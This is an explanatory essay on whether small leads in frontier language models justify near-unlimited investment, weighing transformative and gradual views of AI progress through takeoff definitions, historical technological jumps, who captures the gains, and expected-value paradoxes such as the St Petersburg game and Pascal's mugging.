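# Are small gains in language models worth almost unlimited sums? The dispute between transformative and gradual views of AI progress

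## What the claim is and who holds it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and code, and can operate other software, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable models. They spend very large sums to release new ones every few months, each usually somewhat better than the last. Gerut (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of $175–185 billion for 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Whether modest gains can justify sums this large depends on what a company wins by being ahead, and experts disagree widely about that.

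On one view, a company should pay almost any price to be slightly ahead in AI. Sooner or later, the argument goes, some model will be able to do most of the intellectual work that people are now paid to do, including AI research. Its owner could use it to build the next model faster, so a small lead would grow into a large one. The owner would then collect a prize the size of the world economy, or control whatever technology comes next. Nobody knows in advance which model will be decisive, so every incremental improvement (a gain of the size that separates one release from the next) has some chance of settling the race. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up, so even a small probability of an enormous prize makes the expected value large. In its most extreme form, the position is that a small lead has "effectively unlimited" expected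 value. That phrase is shorthand, and none of the executives quoted below uses it.

The opposing, gradual view is that AI's effects will arrive over decades, because adoption limits them more than capability does. Firms, professions and institutions took a long time to reorganise around electricity and computers, and economists call this slow spread diffusion. Meanwhile, a fast follower, a developer that reaches the leader's earlier level soon afterwards and more cheaply, can undercut the leader before most customers have worked out how to use the product. A small lead then earns an ordinary return for perhaps a few months. People who hold this view can think AI very important and still think it a mistake to pay almost unlimited sums for those months.

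### How labs build a model and measure it

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The first stage of training is pretraining. Engineers split an enormous body of text into short pieces called tokens and feed them to a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. After trillions of these corrections, the lab has a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet at much else.

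Post-training turns the base model into a product. The lab trains it on examples of good answers, then has it attempt tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and reinforces whatever produced the successes. The lab can also spend more computing power when someone uses the model. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told Patel (2026), in the interview *Noam Brown*, that scores on basically any reasoning test rise the longer a model works on its answer. Because long waits are impractical, labs also run many copies in parallel. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, with 10,000 copies that produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours.

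A new release can draw on any mix of a larger pretraining run, better data, more post-training and more computing at the time of use. The mix matters to the dispute because a rival can copy some of these more easily than others. According to 许 (Xu)'s Chinese account of the same interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown gave the parallel set-up at most a tenth of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result and the underlying model the rest.

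How big a gain looks depends on the measure. Pretraining loss is the one closest to the machinery. It captures how badly a base model predicts text that it did not see in training:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. At one half, the loss would be about 0.69. Researchers like the measure because it is smooth and precise, but two labs' figures are comparable only if they used the same text, split into tokens the same way. A fall in loss also does not translate directly into anything a customer would pay for.

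A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks done correctly. The same increase in score removes a larger share of the errors when the score is already high. Going from 50% to 52% removes one error in 25, while going from 97% to 99% removes two in three. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models approach 100%.

Capability indexes get around this by combining many benchmarks into one number. The usual statistical method, which comes from educational testing, assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. The resulting scale has no natural unit, so a buyer who knows only that one model scores ten points higher can tell that it is better, but not by how much.

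The time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Evaluators time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and find the length at which it succeeds, say, half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may need only minutes. Brown gives a rough version for mathematics, which 许 also reports. Models went from school problems that take a person about five seconds to harder ones that take a minute, then to competition problems that take ten minutes and Olympiad problems that take a hundred. The length grew roughly tenfold each year.

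A capability lead is the distance between one lab's best model and a rival's, measured in months or index points. The disagreement is mostly about how to convert that lead into dollars.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Worth nearly any price" can mean several things. The mildest is that a small lead is worth a large but finite sum, so a lab that believes this should still compare that sum with the cost of gaining the lead.

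A bolder claim is that a small lead is worth more than it could cost. Its value need not be infinite for this to be true, because a lab can raise only so much money and buy only so many chips. If the prize is $100 trillion, roughly a year's output for the whole world, and a small lead raises a lab's chance of winning it by one percentage point, the lead has an expected value of $1 trillion. That would cover even the spending plans above. If the prize is half as large and the lead raises the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected value falls to $5 billion, and the plans would look reckless. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the value of a lead depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

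The strongest claim is that a small lead is worth any finite cost. An expected-value calculation can't support this if the prize is finite, because a probability times the prize is never more than the prize itself. Anyone who makes the claim must therefore assume that the prize has no upper limit.

The claim can also be about either reaching a level of capability or having a lead over rivals. A speaker may mean that it is worth a fortune to build a model this capable, or that it is worth a fortune to build it three months before a rival, and evidence for one of these claims may not bear on the other.

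### What the labs have said

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has made one of the more cautious statements. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked whether the industry was about to build too many data centres. Pichai answered that for Google the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much, partly because the equipment lasts for years and the rest of the company can use it, so an overspend would not be a total loss. This argument about unequal risks and limited losses would also make sense for a railway. Earlier on the same call, Pichai remarked that different companies' models were converging towards similar basic capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a small lead decides everything.

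Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, went further in July 2025, announcing that Meta would put hundreds of billions of dollars into computing power "to build superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, in a post that Reece (2025) reproduced. Two months later, in an interview covered by Smith (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, he said that wasting such a sum would be "very unfortunate" but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He explained that if superintelligence is possible in three years, a company that has built for five will be unprepared for the most important technology in history. Fortune (2025) reported that he accepted AI investment might be a bubble but considered missing out the greater danger. He has reasoned the same way about pay, arguing that a company spending that much on computing should do whatever it takes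 to hire the top 50 to 70 researchers, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*.

Zuckerberg weighs a couple of hundred billion dollars against a loss that he describes but does not estimate. His argument is therefore consistent with the claim that a lead is worth more than it could cost, but does not establish it. By August 2026 he was also arguing that superintelligence should be spread widely, with every person able to direct it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026). Meta could earn a good deal by supplying such a thing, but it would not be a winner-takes-all prize.

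The clearest statement about the lead itself is older. In 2023 Anthropic was seeking $5 billion from investors over two years, and TechCrunch obtained its presentation. *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (AIwire, 2023) reports that Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as powerful as those of the day. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This treats the lead itself as a lasting asset. But the presentation was a sales document, and "anyone" could mean established rivals such as OpenAI, or only newcomers. The quoted statement also doesn't estimate how much such a lead would be worth.

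Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come nearest to the claim that any finite cost is justified. He told Stanford students in 2024 that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI as capable as people across most fields. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*, took this to mean that any cost is justified. But Altman set a condition, "As long as we can figure out a way to pay the bills", and he was talking about reaching AGI, a level of capability, rather than about making small gains.

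Altman gave the economic reasoning in *Three Observations*, a 2025 essay. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost by the same factor. If each step cost ten times as much as the last and brought only five times the value, investment would soon stop making sense. Altman argued that the value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that it grows by a larger factor at every step and so must eventually exceed the cost. He concluded that there was "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

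The claim depends on that super-exponential value, which the essay does not measure. It also leaves open who would receive the value. Altman compared AI with the transistor, which spread into almost every part of the economy while people stopped thinking about transistor companies and the gains went to nearly everyone. If AI follows the same path, the spending could be well worth it for the world but a poor investment for the lab that paid.

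OpenAI's priorities are another kind of evidence. In September 2026 Brown reportedly said on a podcast that recursive self-improvement, in which advances in AI speed up further AI research, was by a wide margin the company's top goal, ranked above making models that sell. The remark is second-hand, from a social-media post by Tanay Jaipuria that appears at the top of *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). OpenAI's own account is compatible with the remark but more guarded. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It added that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue.

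A lab can put this work first without expecting a runaway process. According to 许, Brown does not think a hundredfold overnight speed-up is the most likely outcome. He would consider a threefold one enormous, and he sees the main bottleneck as experiments that have to run one after another. Others inside the labs expect more. Thompson (2026) reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has estimated a 60% chance of reaching the threshold for recursive self-improvement by 2028.

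### Other reasons to spend the money

The budgets are weak evidence that executives believe in the prize, because ordinary business motives could also explain them. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82% in the year to mid-2026 because of demand for AI. According to a Fortune article, Anthropic forecast in August 2025 that it would have revenue of up to $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028, when it expected to break even. A firm with prospects like these can justify building many data centres even if it has no expectation of controlling the future.

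Shareholders also influence how much companies spend. Gerut observed that they have rewarded heavy spending when they believed in it and punished it when they doubted the returns. They also dislike falling behind. When Google's next model was delayed in the summer of 2026, analysts pressed Pichai on whether the company had ceded the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. A chief executive under that pressure may spend to match a rival whatever he thinks a lead is worth.

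Critics go further and treat the talk of a prize as part of the fundraising. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that the constant promise of imminent AGI keeps investment flowing. That may be true, but the people making the promise may also believe it. Brown's ranking, if the summary is accurate, suggests that some do, because a lab interested only in this year's sales would put products first.

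### Who disagrees

The opponents have different objections. The best-known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists whose 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, the car and the internet. Thompson groups them with the AI researcher François Chollet, who has pointed out that AI still cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision. All three question how quickly AI's capabilities will change the economy.

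Ramez Naam, a technology writer, expects very rapid progress in AI but calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data indicate to sustain itself. If he is right, self-improvement would not turn a small lead into a large one, however impressive the models become. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the researcher Raffel questions whether frontier models are needed at all. He suspects that a "good enough" model is much smaller than today's largest, and that shrinking such models may be wiser than scaling up.

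Many academic researchers were sceptical too. In a survey of nearly five hundred of them, published in March 2025 and cited by the AI Now Institute, 76% thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those answers predate the Navier–Stokes proof by a year and a half, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

Some well-informed people decline to pick a side. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if, after five years, they had only become cheaper and better in "normal" ways.

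## What "incremental", "gradual" and "transformative" mean

"Incremental", "gradual" and "transformative" could all describe AI at the same time. If an economy grew by 3% every two months, each increase would be incremental, no larger than the world economy's growth in a year now. But twenty-four such increases would double the economy in four years, which would be transformative.

The argument over what a small lead is worth mixes up four questions: how large AI's effect will be in the end, how fast it will arrive, whether progress will be smooth or come in jumps, and whether one company or country will hold the gains or many will share them. Two people who both expect AI's effect to rival that of the industrial revolution can still disagree about whether to pay for a three-month lead, because they answer the other questions differently.

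### How large the change is

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. For a sense of scale, Maddison, in *The World Economy*, estimated that world output grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, a rate that doubles output in about 230 years, and by 1.6% a year from 1820 to 1950, which doubles it in about 44.

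That comparison leaves a lot to judgement, and *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who came across it misunderstood it. Karnofsky had also given a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could develop a technology that drives such a transition, doing everything human scientists would do without their help. It could itself be that technology, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Or it could, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.

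The standard based on jobs and wages is the easiest to measure. An economist could list the tasks people did for pay in 2016, weight them by wages, and work out what share AI can now do at a comparable cost. But the standard concerns only what AI can do, so AI that could do half of all paid work would meet it even if employers took forty years to hand that work over.

Other definitions include speed. According to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra counts AI as transformative if it drives growth in world output to 20–30% a year. AI that came to do half of all work over a century could meet Karnofsky's definition but not Cotra's. So two people who expect the same future can disagree about whether transformative AI is coming.

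### How fast it comes

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow, rather than fast, if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Maddison puts average growth for 1950–98, which he considered the best half-century on record, at 3.9%. Even in the boom years from 1950 to 1973, growth was just under 5%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be unprecedented, at almost five times the post-war average.

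A slow takeoff in this sense is slow only compared with a fast one, in which the economy looks fairly ordinary until some system arrives and doubles output within a year. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, thought a fast takeoff unlikely because a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody would build it first, and it would already change the world almost as much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same words for different timescales, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that the word confuses how smooth the path is with how soon AI arrives, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

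The research group AI Impacts tested a general form of Christiano's rule against the past. Under this rule, whenever world output doubles in some number of years, it has already completed a doubling that took at most four times as long. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* identifies only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC, when the estimates are very sparse, so the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard.

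The gradual view is slower still. Someone who expects AI to spread like electricity, which by Davidson's account took seventy years in Britain and the United States, does not expect output to double in four years, let alone one. Christiano and the gradualists may both say "slow", but they mean very different rates of growth. Davidson calls growth "explosive" at 30% a year, ten times the present rate. Electrification at ten times its actual pace would have taken about seven years.

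World output is also an awkward measure of AI progress. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI could develop steadily and have little visible effect on the economy until just before it dominates. Suppose AI produces 2% of world output and the amount it produces has been growing steadily, tenfold a year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output then rises by 21% in the next year and 151% in the year after. At the start of that second year, output is only about 35% higher than four years earlier. The economy therefore doubles within a year without first having doubled over four, so steady progress in AI would count as a fast takeoff.

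One way around this is to measure what AI can do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do all of them. It gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten. If only tasks in AI research count, the chances fall to about 30% and 70%. The expected course of AI progress is the same in both cases, but AI would reach 20% of research tasks earlier than 20% of all tasks, so takeoff starts sooner and lasts longer by the second measure.

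### Jumps and smooth progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined how often technology jumps ahead of its own trend. The researchers gathered inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each invention, they chose a measure, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, and collected historical data. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

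They measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a machine could process 600 units five years ago, and the record had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine processes 800, the gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. The gain took five years, so the jump is 95 years.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had a jump of at least a century. But some of the data were patchy, and a departure from an earlier trend means little when that trend is unclear. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) sets the doubtful cases aside and lists ten events that each clearly pushed some measure more than a century ahead, including the first working transatlantic telegraph cable, the intercontinental missile and an Egyptian pyramid. About 32% of the trends contained at least one jump this large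 and clear.

That figure probably overstates how often technology jumps, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by examining 50 technologies chosen more or less at random. He found big jumps in 12 of them, or 24%. If only a third of those survived closer study, the figure would be 8%. Even in the trends that AI Impacts had picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps, large and clear jumps accounted for only 14% of progress on average.

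Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic modern example. According to Grace, explosives took about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace notes that the bomb drew on a newly discovered source of energy and that a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so a weapon just below that mass doesn't work at all. The nearest equivalent for AI would be self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI contributes enough to AI research for progress to keep speeding up by itself. The bomb was a jump only on some measures, though. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that it delivered more explosive power per dollar.

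Steam and electricity eventually had enormous effects, but these came gradually. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Maddison's figures show world growth picking up, so people had generations to see the change coming.

Steady progress can also produce a jump. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could stay in the air for the whole trip. The crossing speed then rose to about four times that of the fastest liner. The same could happen with AI in any job where mistakes have serious consequences. A model's error rate might fall steadily for years while employers refuse to use it. Once the rate dropped below what they could tolerate, AI would quickly take over the work. But tolerance for error varies between jobs, so many abrupt changes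 could add up to a fairly smooth one across the economy.

The AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs improved so regularly that Grace singles out a point in 2008 for being four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, was also only a few years ahead. But these are only two cases, and the chess data end in 2018, before the large language models in this dispute.

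Jumps were most common in what Grace calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but aren't the whole purpose of the product. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Its owners never filled its holds, ran it at a loss for years and then sold it. A benchmark score is a feature in much the same sense, so a jump in one is weak evidence of a jump in the model's value.

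### Who holds the gains

Christiano opens his essay by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration that many people share in. This contrast combines two separate matters, how suddenly AI improves and how widely the gains are shared. A sudden advance can spread quickly if rivals can copy it, while one company can end up in control even when progress is smooth, if nobody else can afford to keep up.

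Concentration is measurable, at least in principle, as the share of the total gain that one company or country keeps. A lead is worth the difference it makes to that share:

value of the lead = total gain × (share with the lead − share without it)

If AI added $10 trillion a year to world output, a lead that raised a lab's share of that from 2% to 2.1% would be worth $10 billion a year to the lab. A lead that raised it from 2% to 50% would be worth $4.8 trillion a year. When Altman compares AI with the transistor, he describes a very large total of which the inventors keep very little.

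The speed and smoothness of progress affect how much advantage a lead gives. Suppose two labs follow the same smooth path, three months apart, and what their models can produce grows at the same rate as the economy. The leader is always ahead by three months' growth, which is less than 1% at today's rate of economic growth, about 4% if output doubles every four years, and 19% if it doubles every year. If progress comes in a jump instead, the leader has a new capability for three months that its rival lacks entirely. How much of the gain the leader keeps depends on what it can do in those months and whether it can stop the rival from catching up.

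### What the two sides agree on

Some of the best-known opponents in this debate have worked out together where they differ. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon far exceeding human ability. "AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, came out the same month. That July, Kapoor, Carlini and an *AI 2027* author spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and to their surprise found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he published in November with both groups of authors.

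In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and that it will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Before then, they expect industries to hand over work slowly, as trust in the systems grows. They also expect AI research to speed up only moderately, because when AI takes over one part of it, some other part will hold up the rest.

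Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both sides expected AI to beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but neither would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which proved too cautious when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result ten months after they published.

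They also agree that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as people intend, so AI should not control critical systems by itself. They want developers to disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits. They think a rapid, secret increase in AI capability would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for one.

They disagree mainly about how strong AGI could come about. *AI 2027* treats current models as its forerunners and expects progress to remain continuous but accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a lab can reach strong AGI by scaling up language models. They think it would take long experience in the real world, which limits the pace, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. They accept that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal, and that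 their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution. By Karnofsky's definition, that would be transformative AI. So the two sides disagree much less about the size of the change than their titles suggest, and neither relies on a sudden jump. They differ mainly on speed, and the statement doesn't cover who would keep the gains. If they are right about the years before strong AGI, a small lead in those years should earn about as much as it would in any other important technology. Anyone willing to pay far more must be paying to be near the front when AI takes over AI research.

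The table shows what a lead of a few months would be worth to the leader under different combinations of answers.

| Eventual effect | Speed | Path | Who holds the gains | Value of a small lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Fast | Jump | One actor | Very high |
| Large | Fast | Smooth | One actor | Very high if the lead can grow or shut rivals out |
| Large | Fast | Either | Many actors | Modest for the leader, though the world gains a great deal |
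| Large | Slow | Smooth | One actor | High only if the leader can keep its position for decades |
| Large | Slow | Smooth | Many actors | Ordinary, as with electricity |
| Small | Either | Either | Either | Low, as with the *Great Eastern* |

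## Whether the expected value of a small lead can be unlimited

The case for paying almost any price for a small lead has five premises:

1. Small gains in a model's quality make large differences to what it can do.
2. The better model captures a disproportionate share of the value.
3. A lead lasts, or grows.
4. The prize is vast.
5. A decision-maker should maximise expected value, with no upper limit on how much an outcome can be worth.

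Premises 1 to 4 are claims about AI and markets, which later sections test against the evidence. Premise 5 is about how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, and people have argued over it since the early 1700s. Without it, the argument shows at most that a lead is worth a great deal, not that it is worth any price.

### A finite prize gives a finite answer

If one lab wins the race and the others get nothing, then:

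value of a lead = change in the probability of winning × value of the prize to the winner

Suppose the prize is worth $5 trillion to the winner. A lead that raises a lab's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, say from 20% to 20.1%, is worth $5 billion. If it raises the chance by 0.001 percentage points, it is worth $50 million. The larger sum would cover about ten days of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026, and the smaller one about two and a half hours.

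Both answers are finite, and they differ a hundredfold only because they use different probabilities. Such a probability is usually estimated by counting how often the leader wins, but nobody has finished this race yet.

*Will all this AI investment pay off?* considers the argument that AGI would be worth so much, perhaps a quadrillion dollars or more, that any investment leading to it is worth making. Sergey's rough estimate in the essay is that an investor has about a 2% chance of profiting. It multiplies five guesses: a 70% chance that AGI arrives before investors run out of patience, a 20% chance that the investor picked the right one of five leading labs, an 80% chance that humanity survives, a 90% chance that money still matters afterwards, and a 20% chance that governments let investors keep enough of the gains.

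The result is very sensitive to the guesses. If both of the 20% figures were 50%, the product would be about 13%, and if both were 5%, it would be about 0.13%. This product is the chance that a stake in one lab pays off, but the formula uses how much that chance changes when the lab's model gets slightly better, which is even harder to guess.

A lab that acts on such guesses will also tend to overpay. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the reason, known as the optimiser's curse. If a lab is choosing among ten projects, each worth $1 billion, and it overestimates some and underestimates others, it will pick the project with the highest estimate, which is almost certainly too high. The more speculative the projects, the larger the error is likely to be.

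Valuing each release separately also risks double counting. If a lab would lose the race by missing any one of its next twenty releases, then each release, considered alone, seems to be worth the lab's entire chance of winning. But the lab can win the prize only once. If it spent that full value on each release, it would spend twenty times what the whole programme was worth.

### What "unlimited" would require

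A lead is worth any finite cost only if the value of the prize has no upper limit. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) define value as unbounded if, for any payoff and any number *n*, some larger finite payoff is worth more than *n* times as much. However small the probability of winning, some prize is then large enough to make up for it.

Money does not meet the condition. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and nobody can win more than that in a year. A winner might collect forever, but a dollar in the distant future is worth less than a dollar now. The economist Lengwiler makes the same point about religion, arguing that even the slightest discounting makes the present value of eternal rewards finite. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 trillion a year forever is worth $2 quadrillion today. The sum would be infinite only if the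 income grew at least as fast as the discount rate forever. Even people who believe in explosive growth need not expect that, because growth can be very fast for decades and still run into physical limits.

Anyone who argues that the prize is unlimited must therefore count something other than money. Total utilitarianism holds that the value of the world is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so ten times as many happy lives are ten times as good. A person who accepts this, and thinks that the winner of the AI race will determine how many happy lives there ever are, could hold that the value of winning has no upper limit. But this would be value to the world, not money that a lab could pay its investors.

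Unbounded value also causes trouble for the theory of choice itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists it among four major challenges to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. The oldest example is the St Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first flip, the player gets $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on, with the payout doubling each time. The expected value is:

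½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + … = ∞

A player who maximises expected value should pay any finite sum to play once, although only one game in 512 wins more than $1,000.

The game's expected value is infinite only if the bank can pay any amount. A bank with $100 trillion, about a year's world output, can pay in full when heads comes up within the first 46 flips, and those outcomes contribute $46 to the expected value. All the longer runs together add about $1.40, for a total of about $47.

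Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, gave a different answer in 1738. He thought an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a player should average the usefulness of the payouts, their "utility", instead of the dollars. Schmeidler and Wakker trace the idea of expected utility to this answer in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*. If utility grows as the logarithm of the payout, the game is worth only $4 to someone with no other money. But this helps only with payouts that double. As Beckstead and Thomas note, if utility has no ceiling, someone can always design a game whose payouts grow fast enough to make its expected utility infinite.

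Such a game is better than every one of its possible results, because each result is finite. A player who had just won a billion dollars' worth of utility should therefore give it up to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a variant, the Petrograd game, that always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game. It is obviously better, yet both have infinite expected value. A lab that thought its lead had infinite expected value would face the same problem with its budget. Infinity minus $1 billion equals infinity minus $100 billion, so the lab could not use expected value to justify choosing the cheaper of two ways to get the same lead.

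### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God. A believer gives up a finite amount of time and pleasure and, if God exists, gains an eternity of bliss. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs the finite loss.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells a story in which ruling out infinite rewards doesn't solve the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth about one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal in extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger both has such powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal can expect 100 happy days on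 average in return for one. Pascal puts no upper limit on value and finds no error in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had named the problem two years earlier. Perhaps the best reply is in the story, before the mugger mentions magic. The mugger first offers ten times the contents of the wallet, and Pascal gives him one chance in a thousand of paying. When the offer rises to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers the probability because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. He goes wrong later, when he agrees on a probability that the mugger will keep any promise, however extravagant, before hearing the promise.

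Someone who raises the assumed prize for winning the AI race from $5 trillion to $500 trillion should also lower the probability that one company keeps it. Sergey doubts that any government would let the shareholders of a single company hold nearly all the world's wealth. A larger prize also gives governments and rivals more reason to step in. If the probability falls by a factor of 100, the expected value stays the same.

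This deals with most real offers but doesn't settle the matter of principle, because the probability has to fall at least as fast as the promise grows, and expected-value theory does not require it to. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. Such mistakes would be enormous, because nobody can estimate probabilities finely enough to avoid them. With 1,000 quadrillion days at stake, an error of one in a quadrillion in the probability changes the expected value by 1,000 days.

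A mugger doesn't need to claim magical powers either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, relying on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. This is closer to the AI case, where the vast benefit is at least possible.

### The cost of a ceiling on value

Beckstead and Thomas show that the obvious remedy, an upper limit on value, has a drawback too. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years at about 99.8%. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth, which seems an excellent trade. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years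 that had less than a one in 10^21 chance of working.

Only three responses are possible. One can refuse some swap along the way, even though it offers far more for a tiny extra risk, and would refuse it even if the payoff were larger. One can accept the final ticket. Or one can deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas find all three implausible.

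A ceiling on value leads to the first way out, because once a payoff is close to the ceiling, no increase can make up for the extra risk. Their example of what goes wrong is a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already near the ceiling, the additional years don't make up for the extra second of misery, so the first option is better, though almost nobody would choose it.

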